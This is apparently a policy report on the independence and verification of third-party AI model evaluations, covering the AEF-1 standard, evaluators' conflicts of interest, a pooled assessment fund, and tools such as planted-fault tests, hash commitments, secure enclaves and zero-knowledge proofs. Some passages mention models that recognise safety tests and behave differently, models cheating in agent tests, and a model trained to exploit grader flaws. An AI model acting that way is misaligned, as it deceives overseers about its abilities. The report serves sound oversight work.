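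In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Nearly all of the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

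The study did not test whether auditors altered their findings, so it provides little evidence about capture. Its lesson for AI labs concerns which audits the public sees. If a lab can choose which models an evaluator examines or which results are published, even honest reports will give too favourable a picture. Transluce's terms at OpenAI carry this risk because they rule out publishing results on internal models.

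### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND. It also reports that the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

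Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the working conditions that AEF-1 sets:

- **Access:** at least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally a view of its internals.
- **Computing:** enough for repeated and exploratory tests.
- **Time:** enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Autonomy:** the evaluator's own choice of scope, methods and presentation of results.

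Under section 2.2 of the standard, the lab being evaluated must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including a competitor's shareholding. The checklist turns these rules into specific questions, and an evaluator can publish its answers with its report. In its September letter on embedding, the AI Evaluator Forum names work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early uses of the standard.

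Evaluators wrote much of it. METR staff contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also lists people from Transluce and SecureBio among the authors. Their involvement makes sense because practitioners know where labs apply pressure, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organisations can pass. The European AI Office's endorsement provides some outside scrutiny, although the Office is a client of METR, which advises it on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

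An evaluator that meets AEF-1 once may still be unable to stay independent. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard covers a particular evaluation, while their own framework is used to assess whether an evaluator could keep working on its own terms. They applied it to 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. That is partly true by definition, because their test of independence includes being able to continue without the provider's approval. The finding still identifies a practical problem, because an evaluator that fully controls the design of its tests can lose the resources or access it needs to run them.

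### What the AEF-1 checklist misses

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published two critiques of the Forum in late 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. He asks whether people would call an evaluator of oil companies independent if it had similar ties to BP and Shell.

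Bak-Coleman's network shows that connections exist, but does not measure whether they changed any finding. The direction of any bias is also less obvious than in Gujarat, because a donor with shares in a lab might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who fears AI might prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman argues that public trust depends on the structure, whatever its effect on particular reports. He cites METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

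People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that the standard is full of loopholes. The table compares his main objections with the text of the standard.

| Objection | What AEF-1 requires | How well the objection holds |
|---|---|---|
| It misses recent employment | The checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the lab or its direct competitors | Correct about the checklist; the general duty to disclose could still apply |
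| It misses pending job offers | The same question | Correct about the checklist; METR disclosed one such case anyway |
| It permits competitors' stakes | Disclosure of the stake; the ban on control covers only the lab under evaluation | Correct, though readers should at least learn of the stake |
| Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies | No specific question about donors | Strong, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own |
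| It cannot deal with hopes of future access | Conditions for the current evaluation | Strong, because disclosure would not remove the incentive |

The general duty to disclose covers some of what the checklist misses, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as a relevant conflict. Bak-Coleman gives two examples. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, yet could correctly answer "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. In the other case, a researcher who had left OpenAI and joined METR worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

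The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about job offers and negotiations. Disclosure may not be enough when an assessor has a pending job offer, because readers cannot tell how the offer affected the work. The evaluator should therefore take that person off the assessment until the negotiations are over.

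A competitor's stake in an evaluator is harder to judge, since it could make the evaluator harsher. The Forum's September letter goes further than section 2.2 and says that no frontier lab should own or govern embedded evaluators, which rules out competitors of the lab under assessment too. A small shareholding without a board seat would probably still be allowed. Bak-Coleman points to American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could apply the same rule to its staff.

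Every outside evaluator of a closed model hopes for future access, so no checklist question can remove that hope. Agreements that cover several models would help more. If a lab had promised access to its next three releases and could withdraw it only for reasons set out in advance, such as a security breach, an evaluator would risk less by publishing unfavorable findings about the first.

### Goodfire's investors, client and platform

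Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, has several of these conflicts. It sells the platform it will use to examine OpenAI's models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A round in April 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company.

If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, it benefits in principle when Goodfire's findings embarrass OpenAI. A Goodfire shareholder who hopes to sell to OpenAI has the opposite interest. These interests would not fully cancel out, and neither establishes bias. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid it from assessing OpenAI.

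The platform also creates an incentive that does not depend on who owns shares. A company that sells a tool for finding problems inside models gains when a famous client's assessment shows the tool finding them. It has less reason to publicise false alarms or problems that a cheaper method would have caught. An outside reviewer could compare Goodfire's findings with those of a team that used ordinary transcripts, or test whether the platform detects a flaw planted in a model.

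OpenAI was reportedly interested in buying Goodfire. If it did, and auditors of other labs relied on Goodfire's platform, OpenAI would control a tool used to examine its competitors. Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale AI raised the same worry about control of test questions. A customer could reduce the risk with a contract that lets it keep using a fixed version of the software after a change of owner and bars the new owner from seeing its data.

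These conflicts would matter most if OpenAI cited Goodfire's findings as independent evidence that a model was safe.

### METR's money, computing and staff

METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. By contrast, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owned most of its problems. A small part of METR's income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. METR's ban on donations does not mention outside investors in AI companies, so Bak-Coleman's concern about donors' holdings still applies.

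METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for testing a lab's own model are part of access, and the lab would learn little about METR's priorities by providing them for free. Tokens for everyday engineering are closer to a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. A lab that withdrew them would raise METR's costs across all its work.

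Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator to have only partial control over credits from a provider, since the provider can usually withdraw them. They count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts. This distinction is useful, but it ignores the possibility that the donor may not renew the grant. METR could make its dependence easier to judge by publishing the approximate value of the tokens it receives from each lab and how long it could work without them.

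A lab can also have a lot of influence over an evaluation it doesn't pay for. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days.

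METR disclosed all this and could have withheld its approval. But AEF-1 gives the evaluator control over how it presents results, which is hard to reconcile with a lab's power to edit the text. Publishing METR's draft beside the final version would show readers whether Anthropic had corrected facts or softened conclusions. Where confidentiality prevents that, METR could list the changes by type.

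Personal ties are harder to regulate than payments. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing is a good answer to concerns about a conflict of interest in that investigation, but it does not settle them for METR's later work at OpenAI. Keeping the investigator off that work would be a simple precaution.

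Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives think the established safety and testing groups are too close to the leading labs. Gyges also doubted METR's independence.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture, a large consultancy working with Anthropic alongside METR and SecureBio, also makes money by helping companies adopt Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. An unfavourable report on Claude could therefore hurt sales in another part of Accenture.

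The Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier labs. Accenture would clearly fail this condition if it took on that role. The classic warning is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Andersen overlooked signs of fraud and Enron collapsed.

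Accenture's size offers some protection because it has thousands of other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, while a small company with a single contract might not survive the loss of a lab. Accenture also has plenty of staff for routine work, such as checking whether a lab followed its written procedures. Anthropic could use Accenture for that work and have an evaluator that does not sell Claude services judge whether a model is dangerous.

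### The shortage of qualified evaluators

Evaluators have a reasonable defence of their close ties to labs. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well placed to evaluate models. Someone who has trained a large model knows which records to ask for and which explanations sound wrong, so an evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a lab might be easy to fool, even if it was independent.

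Former lab employees' skill is a good reason to hire them, but it doesn't show that their judgment is free from the influence of conflicts. Audit teams in Gujarat had to include qualified engineers, chemists and biologists, yet the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. An evaluator can use a former OpenAI employee's knowledge without letting that person decide the conclusions of a report on OpenAI. Assigning the person to evaluate other labs doesn't always remove the conflict. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time, and someone with unsold OpenAI shares has a financial interest in how its competitors do.

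Looking outside the field also has drawbacks. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI for clients, but its commercial ties would need the same scrutiny as Accenture's. Elon Musk has suggested that labs in the United States and China review each other's models. Competing labs have the skills, but they would have an obvious interest in the result. Curi reports that some think this is unlikely to happen because competition is so fierce.

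Over time, more money for training evaluators would weaken the argument from scarcity, because a cooling-off rule that is unrealistic when only six people can do a job becomes practical when sixty can.

### A pooled fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that labs pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A lab might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year at top companies, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million at that rate. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

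The formula would undercharge a lab that rents its computers from a cloud company, since the cloud company makes the capital investment. Basing contributions on total computing spending would fix this. The larger question is how much of the Gujarat reform the fund would reproduce.

| What changed in Gujarat | What the fund would do | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Choose the assessors and rotate them | Labs could lobby for assessors they prefer |
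| A flat fee from a central pool | Pay assessors centrally | Labs supply the money and could stop |
| Surprise re-checks of 20 per cent of readings | Require a second person to check the work | No repeat tests by another organisation |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Nothing comparable | Nobody knows the true answer for most safety claims |

The fund would end direct payments from labs to their assessors, which is a real improvement for any evaluator that charges. It would do little for METR, which takes no such payment. Rotation may also achieve less than its supporters expect. Gujarat limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, yet 29 per cent of reports under that system were false.

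Having the fund assign evaluators would do more. It could draw at random from those qualified for a particular job, so that Larkfield could no longer pick the one with the lowest scores. Some specialities may have only one qualified evaluator, which would rule out a random draw. Labs could object to an evaluator over security or a conflict of interest, but the fund should decide whether the objection is valid and publish how often each lab objects.

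A lab could pay its full share into the fund and still give the assigned assessor only a few days of ordinary API access, because paying would not oblige it to open its models. The fund's founding agreement could set minimum access and stop a lab from leaving during an assessment. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for labs that retaliate. A voluntary fund could expel a lab that broke the rules, but it could not shut the lab down, whereas the regulator in Gujarat could close a plant.

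The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, proposes a body that would fund and accredit evaluators. It says that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That overlooks public bodies such as CAISI, which evaluated DeepSeek's models, but it fairly describes much of the evidence on closed models. Accreditation could make it easier to assign evaluators at random by establishing who is qualified for each kind of test. It could also shut out newcomers and critics if established evaluators wrote the entry rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

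Re-checks are the part of the Gujarat reform that the fund most needs to add. It could set aside a tenth of its budget to pay a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of tasks from every assessment. For the repeat to be fair, evaluators would have to deposit their private tools with the fund as a condition of payment, and trust it to keep them from the labs.

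## Ways to verify private tools without publishing them

If a second evaluator repeats a test with a borrowed tool, any fault in the tool will affect both results. So someone has to check the tool, even when its owner has good reasons to keep it private. Financial auditors face a similar problem because much of their evidence comes from the client's own records.

### How financial auditors use a client's records

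The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information produced by the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The auditor should also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. In PCAOB standards, "should" means auditors must meet the requirement unless they can show that an alternative achieved the same purpose.

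A company may also give its auditor electronic records that it received from someone else. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out where such records came from and test whether they were changed. An AI auditor would have the same concern about a vendor's test set received through the lab.

The table applies these checks to an evaluation tool:

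| Check | A client's sales ledger | An evaluation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare entries with contracts and bank payments | Run the tool on models with known defects or abilities |
| Completeness | Start from shipping records and look for missing sales | Compare the reported runs with a full log of all runs |
| Precision | Check that the figures are detailed enough to reveal a material error | Check that the margin of error is small enough to place the model above or below a threshold |
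| Controls | Find out who can change the ledger and whether changes leave a record | Find out who can change the harness, questions or grader, and whether changes leave a record |

Accuracy is the hardest of these to check in AI. A financial auditor can check a ledger against a bank statement, but no comparable record shows a model's true ability to break into networks. An AI auditor has to create cases with known answers or measure the model another way.

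### Reviewing the lab's method

The simplest check is for an outsider to review the lab's testing method. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it to be dangerous in biology and hacking to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. METR reviewed the method and published its review in October 2025.

METR read a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. It then questioned OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI restricted the review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

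METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in biology procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but ProtocolQA, three of the four. A flaw in ProtocolQA could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classed a later model as "High" capability under its safety policy. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, re-ran all the models and added training data closer to the task.

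OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's breakdown adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities in the tests it had already chosen, and two of the six for additional tests.

METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent recommendations and partially addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgment. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had registered them.

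METR's discussion of this recommendation originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, and METR removed this mention on request. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers cannot find out what OpenAI altered on the point that still concerned METR most.

A review like this can catch a poor design while the lab still has time to fix it, and the reviewer doesn't need the code or the weights. But it cannot show that the code did what the lab described. When a financial auditor relies on a company's own specialist, AS 1105 calls for the auditor to test the company's data as well as evaluate the specialist's assumptions and methods. METR reviewed OpenAI's assumptions and methods, then used the published paper to check what OpenAI had changed.

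### Planting faults for the tool to find

An auditor can test a tool's accuracy without looking inside it by running it on models with known defects. Imagine that an evaluator has a private tool for detecting sabotage and wants to use it on the model from Larkfield, the invented lab. The test could work like this:

1. An outside team trains 30 copies of a model to commit sabotage, each in a different way.
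2. The team mixes these with 30 clean copies and removes anything that would identify them.
3. The evaluator runs its tool on all 60 and reports which ones the tool flagged.
4. The outside team counts the missed defects and the false alarms.

The evaluator does not have to show anyone its questions or code. But even if the tool finds all 30 defects, it may still miss some in future. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of a perfect score is

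(1 − m)^30.

Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The tool could therefore miss almost one defect in ten. Lowering this limit to 5 per cent would require the tool to catch every defect in a test of 59, and lowering it to 1 per cent would require the same in a test of 299.

The defects also have to differ in kind. If the team planted ten versions of each of three defects, and the tool always catches either all versions of a defect or none, catching all thirty counts as passing only three tests. By the same formula, the tool could miss up to 63 per cent of the kinds of defect the team might have chosen.

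Planted defects may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. Goyal and colleagues built lie detectors that were nearly perfect on the kind of lie they were trained on but much worse on other kinds. The outside team should therefore keep its choice of defects secret from the tool's owner and include some that resemble problems seen in real models. It could, for example, use the version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research trained to exploit flaws in its grading.

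A test of dangerous abilities needs the opposite kind of check, using a model known to have the ability. If a model has solved most of a set of hacking exercises elsewhere but fails them in a new harness, the harness is probably at fault. This check would have exposed the Larkfield harness that lost passwords.

### Measuring again with a different instrument

Measuring the same thing with a different instrument can reveal a problem that nobody thought to plant. For example, US regulators measured diesel cars' exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published driving pattern. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment that measured their exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit in the California regulator's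 laboratory.

Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software could detect the official emissions test. The software used signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test.

The laboratory's equipment worked correctly, so checking every instrument would not have revealed that the car behaved differently on the road. AS 1105 similarly warns that a company's staff may act differently when an auditor is watching. A model that recognises safety tests could do the same, so a second evaluator should change the situation as well as the software, for example by placing the model in what looks like routine office work.

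When two evaluators disagree, they also have to find out why. If one scores Larkfield's model at 45 per cent and the other at 60, the harness, the questions or the grader could be responsible. The evaluators can narrow this down by lending each other their tools in confidence and running every combination, with the same grader throughout:

| | First evaluator's harness | Second evaluator's harness |
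|---|---|---|
| First evaluator's questions | 45% | 58% |
| Second evaluator's questions | 47% | 60% |

In this invented example, changing the harness adds 13 points and changing the questions adds only 2, so the evaluators should look for the cause in the harness.

Agreement between evaluators can also mislead. If each of two evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of missing a defect and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But if both use the same AI model as a grader, they may miss the same cases, and the chance that both miss the defect could be as high as 20 per cent.

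### Committing to a tool before the test

When a tool is private, outsiders cannot tell whether its owner changed the questions or marking rules after seeing the results. The owner can rule this out with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash or find another file that matches it. The procedure has three steps:

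1. Before the test, the evaluator puts the harness, questions, grader and settings into one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash.
2. The evaluator runs the test and reports the result.
3. A trusted party receives the file in confidence, recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. It can then inspect the questions or repeat the test.

The random number prevents guessing. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only 4^10, or about a million, possible versions. Without the random number, anyone could hash them all within seconds and see which one matched.

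The file should also contain the rules for awkward cases. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated cheating, so an evaluator who could set that rule afterwards could pick the estimate it preferred. Labs can also commit to rules in advance. OpenAI could publish a hash of its "High" capability thresholds before testing a model and later show the thresholds to METR in confidence. METR suggests that labs share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before an evaluation begins.

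An evaluator could still cheat by publishing hashes of 20 different versions and revealing only the one that gave a convenient result. Entering every commitment in a numbered public log would expose this if the evaluator had to account for all of them. A commitment also locks in any mistakes in the file. If Epoch AI had published a hash of the original FrontierMath problems, it could have proved that it never altered them, but 42 per cent would still have contained errors. A matching hash also proves only that the file existed before the test, not that the evaluator used it.

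### Running the test on secure hardware

Secure hardware can show that a test used the committed files. Some processors can create an enclave, a protected area of memory that the chip encrypts so that the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a hash of the software running in the enclave, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before they send the enclave any data.

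*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the audit inside a secure enclave. The lab loads its encrypted model, and the auditor loads its encrypted questions and code. The enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, questions and code. If the lab later serves the model from an enclave too, customers can verify that their answers come from the version the auditor tested. An auditor cannot prove this by comparing the answers of the audited and released models.

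*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., November 2026) reported the first such test to combine one organisation's proprietary model with another's private questions. An earlier trial by the UK AISI and Anthropic had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. The new pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions so that Google could not see them, and graded the answers without seeing the model's weights.

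The design lets each side hide parts of its program if the enclave restricts those parts to an approved list of basic operations that cannot send data out. But in the pilot, rewriting Google's software to fit this rule would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code.

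AVERI depended on Google in another way. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation. The pilot shows that the method can work with a commercial model, but an auditor who distrusted Google would need someone else to verify the attestation. Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work for Google, list this among the improvements still to make.

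Speed is no longer the main obstacle. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues had to run on ordinary processors, which made it extremely slow. Newer enclaves include the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Two studies measured much smaller slowdowns with these enclaves: Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

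| Setup | Cost of the protection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model in an enclave without a GPU | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an unprotected GPU | Schnabl and colleagues |
| Two models on one Nvidia H100 GPU | 15% and 17.5% fewer tokens per second | Wang and colleagues |
| Nvidia B200 GPUs, carefully configured | About 1% to 3% slower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nvidia B200 GPUs, standard software | 30% to 40% slower | Asad and Grunseid |

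Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the enclave business, but their finding that standard software performs badly makes the technology look worse. Even a 40 per cent slowdown would be acceptable for most audits. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. However, they used a single GPU, and the largest models need many working together.

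*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) extended attestation to training and fine-tuning as well as evaluation, with an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations. Security is a more serious concern, because its guarantees exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Other researchers have carried out such attacks with cheap equipment that intercepts data on its way to memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, then ran GPU work outside the enclave while still passing Nvidia's checks.

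A lab that hosts an enclave in its own building could attempt the same attack, so a neutral data centre would be safer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware. This would make a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the model and the questions.

### Proving the calculation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The lab first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer to the question. The auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

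Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an early system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and that checking the proof took about 2 seconds. The paper's own method is far faster, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

Costs have since fallen sharply. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they need per parameter for each token. zkLLM needed 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while a newer system called FlashProve needed 0.56, partly because it ran on better hardware. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, FlashProve's rate implies

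100 billion × 0.56 picoseconds = 0.056 seconds per token.

FlashProve's rate is within the range of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives for published systems. One attempt at a long hacking exercise can use 10 million tokens, the smaller of the two budgets in the UK AISI's test. At FlashProve's rate, proving that attempt would take about six and a half days on one machine. The actual time would be higher, because the rate comes from short texts of about 1,000 tokens and longer texts need more work per token.

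*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) places zero-knowledge proofs among tools that are roughly 5 to 10 years from use. That estimate may be too pessimistic for short question-and-answer tests, where an auditor could already ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. Agent tests will remain harder even with faster proofs, because the proof covers the model's calculations but does not show that the practice network was set up correctly or that the grader marked the result fairly.

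### A verified tool can still measure the wrong thing

Suppose Larkfield's evaluator publishes a hash of its 50 hacking exercises, runs them in an enclave and supplies a proof for every answer. These steps would prove that the evaluator ran those exercises, but the test would still be unsuitable if the exercises mostly test skill at puzzles.

Enclaves, hashes and proofs can show that nobody changed the tool or the result. Planted faults provide some evidence that a tool detects what it should, but only for those faults. Establishing validity, meaning that the tool measures the right thing, requires expert judgment and evidence from outside the test. For example, the evaluator could hire professional hackers to attack a realistic company network with and without help from each of several models. If the models that score highest on the tool's exercises don't help the hackers most, the exercises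 are measuring something other than how much a model helps attackers.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, not just validate the ones a company has selected. Otherwise, a lab could pick a narrow test that its model is bound to pass, then obtain the strongest possible proof that nobody tampered with the test.

### Audit cards as a minimum disclosure

Readers can judge a secret tool only if its owner describes how it was used and checked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany every evaluation. The summary covers six topics, and the evaluator explains its choices, assumptions and limitations for each. The evaluator can publish the summary separately or include the information in its main report.

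Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by labs and outside evaluators. A report received 2 points for covering a topic thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The last column of the table lists suggested additions to a card when the tool is private.

| Topic | Average score out of 2 | What to add for a private tool |
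|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the evaluation | 0.75 | Who owns the tool and who can change it |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 | Evidence that the tasks represent the real risk |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 | Results on planted faults, the grader's error rates and the size of any holdout set |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | Which parts of the tool the lab could see |
| Integrity, such as payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 | The hash, its date and any other versions the evaluator committed to |
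| Review and communication | 1.10 | Who inspected the tool and what they could not see |

The reports were weakest on the information readers most need when they cannot inspect a tool. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified what access or resources the evaluators had, and only 3 gave details of how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that disclosed and justified having no outside review could receive full marks for that item.

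Official rules did little to address the lack of disclosure. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that 8 required or recommended disclosure about integrity and only 2 about access.

A card commits the evaluator to specific statements that a later reviewer, a court or a former employee could contradict, although it cannot prove that those statements are true, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. "We validated the tool internally" is almost impossible to disprove, but an outside team could confirm a statement such as "the tool found 28 of 30 planted faults, and this outside team kept the list."

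The card should also include when the result expires, which none of the 20 reports did. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For Larkfield, this could happen with a new version of the model, a change to its safeguards or a leak of the exercises.

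## Public tools, public evaluators and what the law requires

When an evaluation tool's code is public, readers can check it themselves instead of trusting its owner or a reviewer. Governments maintain some of the most widely used public tools. A few governments have also passed laws on who may evaluate a lab's models and what the evaluator may see.

### Inspect and other public tools

The UK AISI maintains Inspect, an open-source harness that includes many public tests. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar package called Moonshot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such software because evaluators who write their own tend to introduce new mistakes, and because shared software makes tests easier to repeat.

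Private evaluators and labs use Inspect too. METR moved its time-horizon measurements to it, and Anthropic built Petri on it. Because Inspect is modular, evaluators who disagree about a result can swap one part of a test at a time to find the cause. Two evaluators using Inspect can still get different scores, since each chooses the prompts, the token budget and the number of attempts.

CAISI has contributed more to methods than to software. The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guide to automated tests. CAISI has also published advice on models that cheat in agent tests and written a paper with the UK AISI on how to analyse logs.

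Universities and non-profits run many of the open benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues, and Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls HELM and Inspect "a real start", but evaluators still lack test suites designed for particular fields and a common format for results. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that numbers from different firms are hard to compare if everybody invents their own test.

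### The international guidance of July 2026

The Network brings together public institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first best-practice document, completed in July 2026, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

Some of its most useful advice concerns tuning. To draw out a model's full ability, an evaluator has to experiment with prompts and settings. If the evaluator then reports the score on the same questions, it will be too high, because some settings did well by luck. The Network therefore suggests dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap:

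- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings
- about 20 to 30 per cent for the final score

This leaves few questions for the final score when a test is small. The evaluator of Larkfield, the invented lab, had 44 usable hacking exercises, so the final set would contain about 13. If the model solved six of them, its score would be 46 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 23 to 71 per cent. With all 44 exercises, the interval was about 31 to 60 per cent. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. An evaluator with few private questions could instead tune on similar public ones and save every private question for the final score.

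The Network also says that evaluators should always mark answers by the same rules, but may vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. This supports giving each model a harness that suits it, as long as the grader stays the same. A shared grader can still make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, as OpenAI's did on those from Anthropic's models.

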